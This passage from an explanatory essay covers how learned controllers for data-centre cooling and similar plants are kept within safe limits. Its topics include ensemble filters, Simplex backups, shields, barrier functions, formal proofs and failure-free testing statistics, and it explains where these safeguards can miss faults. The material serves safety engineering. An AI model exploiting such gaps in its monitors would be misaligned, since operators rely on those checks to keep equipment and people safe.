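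The linear equations are a further problem. Liu and colleagues argue that meeting their linear condition is enough to make most nonlinear systems controllable too, but *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks* (2019) disputes this in its title. For a broad class of nonlinear networks, people can achieve the more modest goal of steering the system to one of the states where it could settle on its own. They do this by overriding the right set of nodes, which they can choose from the wiring without knowing the parameters. This is closer to how operators return a plant to a familiar operating mode, and it is more encouraging for people with incomplete knowledge.

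### Whether a good controller must contain a model

Liu, Slotine and Barabási begin their paper by calling control the ultimate proof of our understanding of a system. The title of Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, is a well-known claim from cybernetics that seems to support them. If it were true in the ordinary sense of the words, nobody could build a good controller for a plant without somehow putting a model of the plant into it. A controller's success would then be evidence that it contained a faithful model, even if nobody could read that model.

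Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less. The regulator observes the state of the system and picks an action, and the state and action together determine the outcome. A good regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which means they vary as little as possible. Suppose two actions lead to the same outcome on hot days. A regulator can alternate between them without making the outcomes vary more, but the simplest regulator always picks the same one, so its action depends only on the state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this dependence a model. A table with the rows "cold: heat", "mild: off" and "hot: cool" would count as a model, though nobody could use it to predict how fast a building warms up. Minimum entropy also doesn't measure whether the outcome is useful. A chiller controller that kept the water at exactly 20 °C every day would meet the standard perfectly, even if the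 building needed colder water.

*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that the original good regulator theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state and no randomness, and few infrastructure operators have either. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) add that the proof does not establish the claim in the original paper's title even if its assumptions are granted, because it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. The post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in the real world and that it is of little immediate use with neural networks.

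Several people have tried to repair the good regulator theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows the outcomes to be random. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* identifies an information bottleneck as one condition under which a regulator must build an internal model. If a controller must compress its observations into a limited memory before it learns which of many tasks it will face, the best compact memory keeps whatever the observations reveal about the system's state. This is a closer description of an AI agent that handles many kinds of fault than of a valve loop with a single job. The result applies only to optimal regulators with no wasted memory, and nobody can assume that a trained network is one.

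Virgo and colleagues instead define a model differently. They start with a set of acceptable states, such as a room between 19 °C and 25 °C, and call a controller a good regulator if, from at least some starting conditions, the controller and its surroundings stay in acceptable states forever. They prove that an observer can then always interpret the controller as having beliefs about its surroundings that it updates with new measurements. Roughly, the observer takes each internal state of the controller to represent all the outside conditions that can occur alongside it without the controller losing control.

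This theorem needs almost no assumptions, but the model it guarantees may be trivial. By this definition, a heater stuck on one setting is a good regulator if that setting happens to suit the climate. The only belief attributed to it is that conditions are within the range it can handle. Such beliefs are also partly the observer's choice, so another observer could attribute different ones to the same heater. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a learned controller contains a detailed model of the plant, and even weaker evidence that its operators have one.

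Control theory has a narrower result with stronger assumptions, the *internal model principle*, which Virgo and colleagues trace to Francis and Wonham in 1976. For a linear plant, a control loop can completely cancel a type of disturbance, and keep doing so as the plant's parameters drift, only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. The loop with *L* = 100 always left an error of about 1%. The integral part of a PID controller removes that error by adding up past errors until none remains. This works because an element that holds a constant value is a model of a constant disturbance. The integral part contains no model of the chillers, so the valve loop can hold the water at 8 °C as the pumps wear. To cancel the daily temperature cycle completely, the loop would need an element that oscillates once every 24 hours, so its designers would have to know about the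 cycle in advance.

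## How are learned controllers kept within safe limits?

A learned controller's good performance reveals little about what it has learned, so engineers put most safeguards outside the network. They restrict the actions it can choose from, check each chosen action before it reaches the equipment, and keep simpler rules as a backup. Google built cooling controllers of this kind for its data centres and later adapted them for other buildings. It has published accounts of how the safeguards work and where they failed.

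### Google's eight safeguards

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some new practices from it but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether the software could make the changes itself.

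Google's 2018 AI system controls data centre cooling directly. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud collects a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that meets the safety constraints, and sends it to the data centre. The local control system checks the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

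Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Uncertainty estimation removes low-confidence actions, and two-layer verification runs checks in the cloud and on site. While the controller runs, the cloud and the plant stay in constant communication, and a monitor checks for broken constraints. If the controller breaks one, the system automatically moves to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden jumps in equipment settings. The older rules remain as a backup, and a human override takes precedence over the AI's actions.

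Of the eight safeguards, only uncertainty estimation relies on the networks' own estimates of how uncertain their predictions are. The rest would work in much the same way with any black box, so engineers can build them without understanding the network. But they depend on people having written the right constraints. A second check on site catches a fault in the cloud software, but it won't catch a limit that is missing from both the cloud and on-site lists.

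Google also confined the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. The data centres' cooling efficiency was initially 12% better than before AI control, and around 30% better after nine months. This comparison can't fully separate the controller's effect from other changes, and Gamble and Gao give no count of broken constraints or failovers. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts that an earlier figure, a 40% cut in cooling energy from the 2016 recommendations, was criticised as not reproducible.

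### Trials in two buildings

A later experiment gives much better evidence. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and Trane, a provider of building-management systems, tested a similar controller at two sites. One was a chiller plant that cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

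Every five minutes the controller read 50 measurements, which the team had selected from 176, and set 12 *action dimensions*. These included the water temperature at each chiller, the flow through the condenser pumps and the number of cooling towers in use. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on measured values. An action constraint, such as a maximum setpoint, is easy to guarantee because the software can exclude any action that would violate it. A constraint on a measured value, such as a limit on how warm the water gets, is harder to guarantee because the value also depends on the weather, the building and the equipment.

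For three months at each site, the team alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's existing rules, so that both faced similar weather and weekly patterns of use. They discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so an average plant might have saved more.

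The safety result was more modest, with the controller meeting the constraints on measured values most of the time, about as often as the rules did. It also saved less in hot weather and at high load, when mistakes are hardest to absorb. Luo and colleagues think the savings were smaller because the equipment was running close to its maximum, which left little to optimise.

### Penalties and filters

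A designer could teach a controller its limits by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever it breaks one. Luo and colleagues considered this and found it very hard to get people to name specific penalties. Setting one means deciding, for example, how many kilowatt-hours it is worth to keep a clinic's water from getting half a degree too warm.

Penalties also tend to limit the total number of violations, but an operator may need to prevent every one. In *RL2Grid*, a benchmark designed with grid operators, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) note that limits at every instant describe power systems better, but that cumulative limits are often easier to fit into existing training methods. Their simulated tasks last a month and are divided into 8,640 five-minute steps. If a controller were allowed to overload a line in 0.1% of those steps, it could do so for eight steps in a row, or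 40 minutes. It would stay within its limit but might still damage the line.

A simple way to limit a learned controller is to penalize forbidden actions or, if it is a language model, to write the limits into its prompt. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) reject both methods in *Assured Autonomy* because a penalty does not make forbidden actions impossible and a prompt is not an enforceable constraint. They argue that the model should only propose actions, and something separate should decide which ones go ahead.

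The trials in the two buildings used a filter for this. In each cycle:

1. The software generates up to about 100,000 candidate actions, all of which satisfy the action constraints.
2. Ten neural networks predict, for each candidate, the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest level that each constrained measurement will reach. The group of networks is called an *ensemble*. All ten have the same design and learn from the same records, but they start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order.
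3. For each upper limit *u*, the software takes the average prediction μ and the standard deviation σ of the ten predictions. It drops the action if μ + ασ > *u*, where α is a multiple that the designers choose. Luo and colleagues set α to 1.
4. From the actions that remain, it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a further penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5% of cycles it tries a promising but uncertain action instead, in order to learn from the result.
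5. The building-management system applies its own safety checks and can change the action before the equipment receives it.

Suppose the chiller plant's water must not exceed 12 °C and, for simplicity, the filter uses five networks. For action A, they predict peaks of 11.3, 11.4, 11.5, 11.6 and 11.7 °C. The average is 11.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The filter adds the two to get 11.64, which is below 12, so it keeps the action. For action B, which would save more energy, the networks predict 11.0, 11.3, 11.6, 12.2 and 12.4 °C. The average is 11.7, still below the limit, but the standard deviation is about 0.53. The sum is 12.23, so the filter drops the action. The predictions for B vary more, perhaps because the records contain few similar actions, and the filter is stricter when predictions vary more.

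Now suppose that mineral scale has built up in a heat exchanger, which never happened in the training data, and that action A will actually take the water to 12.6 °C. The networks' predictions don't account for the scale, so they still agree on about 11.5 °C. The filter keeps the action, and the water exceeds the limit by 0.6 °C. Tripling α would not help, because 11.5 + 3 × 0.14 is 11.92, which is still below the 12 °C limit.

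Each network's prediction is the true value plus a shared error *b* plus an individual error *e*ᵢ. The standard deviation σ depends only on the *e*ᵢ, because *b* moves all the predictions by the same amount. If the individual errors average out, the filter is safe when the networks' shared underestimate is no bigger than ασ. In the example, the shared underestimate is 1.1 °C and ασ is only 0.14 °C, but an operator couldn't detect this from the ensemble's output.

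Choosing α = 1 is not especially cautious either. If the true value followed a bell curve around the average with standard deviation σ, an action at the edge of the filter would break the limit about one time in six. An optimiser often picks actions near that edge, because warmer water usually takes less energy to make. Searching 100,000 candidates adds to the problem, because the networks are more likely to have misjudged the best-scoring candidate than a typical one.

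*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that redundant copies remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. The usual answer is to add a check that uses a different kind of algorithm or sensor. In the chiller plant, this could be an engineer-written heat calculation based on the water's flow and temperature, which would probably show the loss of cooling caused by the scale.

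### What went wrong in the trials

The first predictive models often made no use of the actions. Trane's rules were deterministic, so many settings had stayed the same throughout the historical records, and a model could predict well from the weather and the load alone. This would have defeated the filter, because it would have passed or rejected all the candidate actions together. Close agreement among ten networks trained on the same records would not rule out this problem.

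The usual accuracy score did not reveal the fault because the models were accurate on the old data. Luo and colleagues wrote tests of cause and effect to catch it. They used historical data and help from cooling experts to establish a few dozen relationships that a sound model should reproduce. For instance, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. Each test changes a single action in one recorded moment, such as the number of chillers, and compares the change in the model's prediction with the expected change. The average error over all the tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

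To pass, the team gave each part of the model fewer inputs and accepted lower ordinary accuracy. Even then, the model failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affects energy use. The team ended up training it only on data from days when the learned controller was running, although they had about ten times as much data from days run by the rules. This worked because the learned controller had tried more varied actions. A safer, less varied history can therefore leave a model less able to predict what actions do.

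The constraints were also hard to specify. Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance, let alone in mathematical form. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities through nested maximums and minimums. In some cycles the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action, so the plant went back to running on the old rules. In others they ruled out actions that had caused no problems under the old rules, and the team worked with Trane to relax them. The team found these mistakes because overly tight constraints either leave no permitted actions or block actions the plant would take under the old rules. A missing constraint goes unnoticed until the controller does something that someone objects to.

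Sensors drifted, stuck, dropped out or gave physically implausible readings, and some used different units from the constants in the constraints. Luo and colleagues count the controller's response to one fault as a success. The temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, whose limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F in the pipe and saved energy. But technicians recalibrate sensors, and the team's data include a sudden jump after a recalibration. If someone corrected the chiller's sensor overnight, a setpoint of 47 °F would produce water at 47 °F, and the controller would be wrong until it adapted. Routine maintenance can therefore cause a distribution shift that the technician has no reason to expect.

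The team also kept some decisions away from the model. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, and a filter with that horizon cannot reject an action whose harm appears after an hour. Because a chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run.

The old rules ran the plant by default and took over when the other precautions failed. The learned controller could act only after an operator at the building had flipped a switch. The system disabled it automatically if it broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or produced no action, and either company could also disable it by hand. Someone then had to flip the switch again before it could return. Luo and colleagues could not establish which of their precautions mattered most, because the trials were too short to test them one at a time by running different versions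 side by side through a wide range of weather.

### Other plants since 2025

Results from working plants are still scarce. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, who trained a controller on recorded data and saved 14–21% of the energy when they deployed it in a production data centre. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites an earlier deployment at a tropical facility that saved 5.5% at part load and 3% at full load. The paper describes this kind of control as still in its early stages in production-scale data centres. These percentages cannot be compared with one another or with Google's, because each depends on how well the plant ran before.

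Much other work uses real data without giving a model control. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) conservatively estimates what different settings would have saved at an exascale computing site, which has some of the world's fastest machines. Unlike Luo's models, its models have a built-in rule that more heat or more coolant flow can never reduce the predicted cooling power. The rule holds for every input, whereas Luo's tests check such relationships only at chosen points. However, this kind of rule protects only the relationships that the designers included, and only if they got the direction right.

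*LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes several steps between simulation and full control. One is a *shadow mode*, in which the controller receives live measurements and computes actions, which the software records but does not carry out. This is a safe way to find broken sensors and absurd proposals. It cannot show how the plant would have responded, because the old controller is still running the plant. The data also lack variety, the same problem that led to wrong predictions from Luo's first models.

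*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that one method led to far fewer temperature violations than adding penalties to the reward, while still saving substantial power. The method first trained the controller to imitate an existing one, then corrected its actions before they took effect. This supports the idea that limits work better as a separate step, but the comparison tested imitation and correction together, so it doesn't show how much correction contributed on its own.

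### A backup controller with a guarantee

The reliability of the filter in the two buildings depends on how accurate its predictions are. *Runtime assurance* is designed to guarantee safety even if the learned controller is completely wrong. Its classic form is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers originally proposed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them while the systems were running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

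The guarantee depends on a *safe region*, the set of states from which engineers can prove that the safe controller will keep the plant within its limits. The monitor lets the learned controller continue only if the plant is certain to still be in that region at the next check. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over while it can still succeed. Repeating this argument at every check shows that the plant stays within its limits, whatever the learned controller does.

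Suppose the chiller plant's water warms by at most 0.2 °C a minute without cooling, and the backup needs ten minutes to take effect. The water could warm by 2 °C in that time, so the backup can guarantee the 12 °C limit only if it starts when the water is at 10 °C or below. If the monitor checks every five minutes, the water could warm by another 1 °C between checks. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup whenever it finds the water above 9 °C, so the learned controller cannot use the top three degrees of the permitted range.

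Checking every minute would raise the threshold to 9.8 °C. If engineers could show that the water never warms faster than 0.1 °C a minute, the threshold would be 10.5 °C even with checks every five minutes. Better knowledge of the plant lets the learned controller operate over a wider range. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) observe that this is true of Simplex in general, because the size of the region that engineers can certify limits what the learned controller may do. For mobile robots, they use several backup controllers and calculate the safe region as conditions change. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, but a robot that can stop is an easier case than a grid or a hospital's cooling, where stopping is itself a failure.

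*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls the asymmetry between the two controllers fundamental. The safe controller only has to maintain or recover safety, not match the other's performance, so it can be simple enough to verify. This is probably the most useful idea in the field for people who only partly understand their plant. The proof in the chiller example depends on a thermometer that reads correctly, a backup that responds within ten minutes and water that warms by at most 0.2 °C a minute, but not on any facts about the network. If a heat wave or a new rack of servers makes the water warm faster, the proof no longer applies.

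Google's controllers resemble Simplex, but the one in the two buildings lacked Simplex's guarantee. The system automatically removed the controller only after it had broken a constraint by more than the tolerance, and the fallback sometimes broke constraints too. That may be reasonable when a violation makes a shopping centre stuffy. A plant that cannot tolerate a single violation needs to switch before one occurs, and to a backup that someone has verified.

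How to return control to the learned controller is less settled. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can return it once the system is safe and stable again, whereas the trials required a person to do so. Automatic return preserves more of the savings, but it can put a controller back in use before anyone has diagnosed its fault.

### Shields and barrier functions

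A *shield* blocks or replaces a single bad action and leaves the learned controller in charge, which is less drastic than handing over the whole plant. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) explains that a shield's rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, with terms such as "always" and "until". Software uses these rules and a simplified model of the plant to work out which actions could make a later violation unavoidable.

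Suppose a cooling system has two chillers and a tank that holds eight minutes of cold water. The tank must never run empty, and a chiller may not restart within ten minutes of stopping. The first chiller stopped one minute ago, and the learned controller now proposes to stop the second. This would not immediately break either rule, but the tank would be empty in eight minutes and the first chiller cannot restart for nine, so the shield blocks the action. If the first chiller had stopped three minutes ago, it could restart in seven, and the shield would allow the action, assuming that a restarted chiller cools at once.

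A shield guarantees that the rules will hold for every sequence of events in its model. The guarantee applies to the real plant only if the model covers everything the plant can do, including days when the tank lasts only six minutes. The model must also be small, but the number of states multiplies with each chiller added. With time in whole minutes, each chiller is either running, ready to restart or in one of ten minutes of waiting, which makes 12 states. Ten chillers have 12¹⁰ combinations, about 62 billion, even without the tank.

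*Control barrier functions* do a similar job for quantities that vary continuously. Engineers choose a function *h* of the plant's state that is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the limit. They then require

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −κ*h*

where κ is a positive constant. The plant may approach the limit, but ever more slowly, since *h* can never fall below *h*(0)*e*^(−κ*t*), which stays above zero. For the water, let *h* = 12 − *T*. If heat warms the water by at most 0.2 °C a minute and the chillers cool it by *u*, the condition becomes

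*u* ≥ 0.2 − κ(12 − *T*)

With κ = 0.1 per minute, the filter requires no cooling at 10 °C, 0.1 °C a minute at 11 °C and the full 0.2 °C a minute at 12 °C. If the learned controller proposes less, the filter raises the cooling to the required rate. With several actions and limits, finding the nearest permitted combination is a *quadratic programme*, a standard kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes a safety layer for data-centre cooling that uses heat-flow equations in this way, so that a controller can also learn with fewer violations of its limits.

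The proof assumes that the chillers can deliver the cooling the formula requires. If they can cool by only 0.15 °C a minute, no permitted action exists near 12 °C, and the engineers need a different *h* that makes the filter act earlier. The new *h* must also account for delay, because cooling that arrives ten minutes late does not satisfy a condition that must be met immediately. Jäger and colleagues identify two practical drawbacks of safety filters. The filters have to solve an optimisation problem while the plant is running, and they can cause *chattering*, in which the action flips rapidly back and forth. On a compressor, chattering could cause the wear that the restart rule is meant to prevent.

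All these methods need someone to write the limits as formulas, which is much harder to do for an AI agent's actions. An agent may have valid permissions and use correct syntax to delete a group of servers, yet cause a disaster because those servers were live. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* proposes a gate that admits an agent's change to a cloud system only after a group of certifiers approves it. The gate can strictly enforce this procedure, but it can give only probabilistic assurance that the change makes sense. If the certifiers are similar language models, they could also be wrong together, like the ten networks.

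### Proofs about the network

Engineers can also try to prove properties of the network itself. They choose a range for each input and a property the output should have, for example that whenever the water is between 11 °C and 12 °C, the network never outputs a warmer setpoint. Verification software then proves that the property holds for every combination of inputs in those ranges, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

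Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any fixed pattern of units that are on and off, the network is just a linear formula and is easy to check, but there can be too many patterns to check one by one. In Luo's networks, the route to each prediction passes through three hidden layers of 128 units each. If these were ReLUs, the 384 units would allow up to 2³⁸⁴ patterns, about 4 followed by 115 zeros. The verification problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, an open question in computer science. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how long any particular controller will take to check.

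Practical tools avoid checking most of the patterns by calculating bounds. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0 and 1, two units both output *x*, and the network subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0. A tool that tracks only the range of each unit gives bounds of −1 and 1, because it ignores the fact that the two outputs are always equal. Splitting the input range in half narrows the bounds to −0.5 and 0.5, but the tool then has to check two cases. This method never proves anything false, though its bounds can be too wide to prove something that is true, and this is generally more likely in larger networks.

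A proof about a neural network applies only to one fixed set of weights. Luo's team retrained their networks every day, so they would have needed a new proof daily. The proof also covers only the chosen input ranges, which a record heat wave can exceed. Finally, a proof that the *predicted* temperature stays below 12 °C does not show that the water will. To prove that the water will stay below 12 °C, engineers have to combine the network with a model of the plant, and the result again depends on how well they know the plant.

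### Proofs about the surrounding software

Every safeguard so far relies on ordinary software, such as the code that reads the sensors, applies the filter and switches to the fallback. Proving that such code is correct used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its language model Claude, in collaboration with the company Theorem, has proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

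The team started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements. Each one asserts that the program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs it found along the way. This partly solves the problem of AI writing control software faster than people can review it, since a proof checker can keep up.

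The proofs cover single-threaded programs on a model of a RISC-V chip and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. They do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs or compute the right answer. In the two buildings, some sensors used different units from the constants in the constraints. A filter that compares 50 °F with a limit of 12 °C without converting the units is wrong every time, even if it is proven never to crash.

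To rule out errors like this, someone has to write a specification of what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification services, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specifying and modelling have become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project that proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal with about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and chip description that people have to trust. Reading those lines is a lot of work but feasible, and nobody needs to read the proofs themselves.

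Users of a verified program must also trust whatever runs beneath it. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzz-testing a verified compression program revealed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language the program was written in. Proofs about the final machine code reduce how much must be trusted. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents such a proof for a complete Linux program on the x86 chips found in most servers, so nobody has to assume that the compiler is free of bugs. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean many different things when they call a system formally verified.

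For a cooling plant, a realistic aim would be to prove that the filter applies every listed limit to every candidate action, in the right units, and that the switch to the fallback always works. Such a proof seems within reach in 2026, and it would rule out some of the faults that Luo's team had to find by hand. It would not identify the limits that the facility managers could recognise but had not yet written down.

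## How well can failures be predicted before a system goes live?

When engineers can't write down every limit, or can't prove that a controller stays within the limits they have written down, they run the system and count its failures. Often there are none, and they have to decide how strongly that suggests the system is reliable.

### What failure-free testing shows

If a system gets through *n* independent trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A system that fails with probability *p* on each trial has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of getting through all *n*, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*). When *p* equals 3/*n*, this chance is about *e*^(−3), or 5%, and it is smaller for any higher failure rate. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, apply this to a target of one failure in a billion runs and find that a tester would need three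 billion runs without a failure.

Under this rule, if a chiller plant runs for a year without breaking a constraint, its operators can rule out only rates above three failures a year. The controller made about 105,000 decisions in that time, one every five minutes, but these are not independent trials, because a decision at 14:05 on a mild afternoon is almost a repeat of the one at 14:00. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this kind of dependence by giving a run that follows a failure its own, unknown chance of failing.

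*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that they are at least as safe. If people did die during the test, the cars would have to drive much further. Showing that they are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to cover such distances, and concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

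### Waymo's crash record

Ten years later, Waymo's taxis have almost covered the shorter distance. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. By the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places (roughly 180 instead of 1,020), and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death (about 3 instead of 58).

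These figures are strong evidence about injuries because injuries are fairly common. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so by the 3/*n* rule a fleet would need only about 0.8 million miles without an injury crash to show, at the 95% standard, that its rate is no higher. Deaths are much rarer. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the same standard. A large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but that conclusion is inferred from the injury data.

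The comparison with human drivers depends on several choices. Waymo raises the human crash figure because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it represents the average driver rather than a careful one. It also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

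Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million of the driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. The study found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both Austin results could be correct, since they measure different crashes over different periods, but the disagreement is a reason not to apply the overall average to a new city.

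### Failures that hit every unit together

A good average can also hide the failures that matter most to a fleet's operator. For example, two fleets of 1,000 cars could both average one breakdown per thousand car-days. In the first, each car breaks down on one day in a thousand, independently of the others, so about one car a day needs a tow truck. In the second, a shared fault stops every car on one day in a thousand, and there are no other breakdowns.

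The second fleet has a 69% chance of going a year without a breakdown. If it does, its managers could divide 3 by 365,000 car-days and conclude that a car breaks down at most once in about 120,000 days, when the true rate is more than a hundred times higher. This calculation wrongly treats each car-day as a separate trial. A shared fault affects every car at once, so the year provides only 365 trials, one for each day, however many cars the fleet has.

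Even counting days may overstate the number of trials. If the danger is a heat wave, each heat wave is one trial. When a fleet or a cooling plant has come through 15 of them without failing, we can rule out only a failure rate above 20% per heat wave. The same applies to software updates and to blackouts, such as the one in San Francisco that left many of Waymo's cars needing help at once. Crash statistics would also miss much of the harm. Waymo's comparison counts only collisions in which its own vehicle made contact, so a hundred cars that stopped in the road and delayed fire engines might not add any crashes to the count.

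### Why testing cannot reach the highest targets

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the classic argument about these limits in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, before machine learning was used in control rooms. They wrote about hand-programmed software, including aircraft systems that must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They argued that nobody can show that a system meets this target, though they considered it reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

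Suppose an observer with no prior opinion watches a program run for a time *t*₀ without failing. With a standard way of representing ignorance, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. An observer would have to watch it for a billion hours, more than 100,000 years, to give it an even chance of lasting another billion.

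Littlewood and Strigini then consider ways around this problem. Engineers can fix each fault as it appears, but they tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one military command system, about twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault. A good development method helps only a little. If all ten products built with it have succeeded, an observer who again started with no opinion would give the next one an 11/12 chance of success. Independent teams can write several versions of a program that vote on the result, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Proofs apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

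All of this evidence together is better than any one piece, but they judge that it still falls well short of what the most critical systems need. After a short test, an observer can be confident that a program is very reliable only if they were almost as confident beforehand.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier work and found its basic message still valid. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability people can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing people can pay for.

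Learned controllers probably make failures harder to predict. The team that ran the cooling trials in two buildings retrained its networks every day, so no single version built up a long operating record. To use the combined record of all the versions, someone has to argue that each new version is at least as good as the last.

### Evidence from outside the tests

One reply is that assessors usually know something before the test begins. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) redoes Kalra and Paddock's calculation for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the self-driving cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. The assessor has no firm view about the other 10%, so the method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, assigns it to the least favourable case. Here that case is cars that are only just worse than human drivers,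 because they are the hardest to tell apart from safe cars.

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are safe enough has odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. If *p* is the human death rate per mile and ε is the rate of the much safer car, *n* miles without a death multiply the odds by *e*^(*n*(*p* − ε)). Raising the odds from 9 to 19 takes 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million.

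Most of the saving comes from the initial 90% confidence, so the argument depends on whether that confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem that can bring the car to a safe stop, much like the verified backup in a Simplex architecture. This is a reasonable basis for some confidence, but putting a number on it requires a record of how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

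The method also penalizes failures heavily. After 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a claim for which Kalra and Paddock required 5 billion. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that if the assessor has specified too little in advance, the most cautious calculation treats any failure as very strong evidence that the software is almost completely unreliable.

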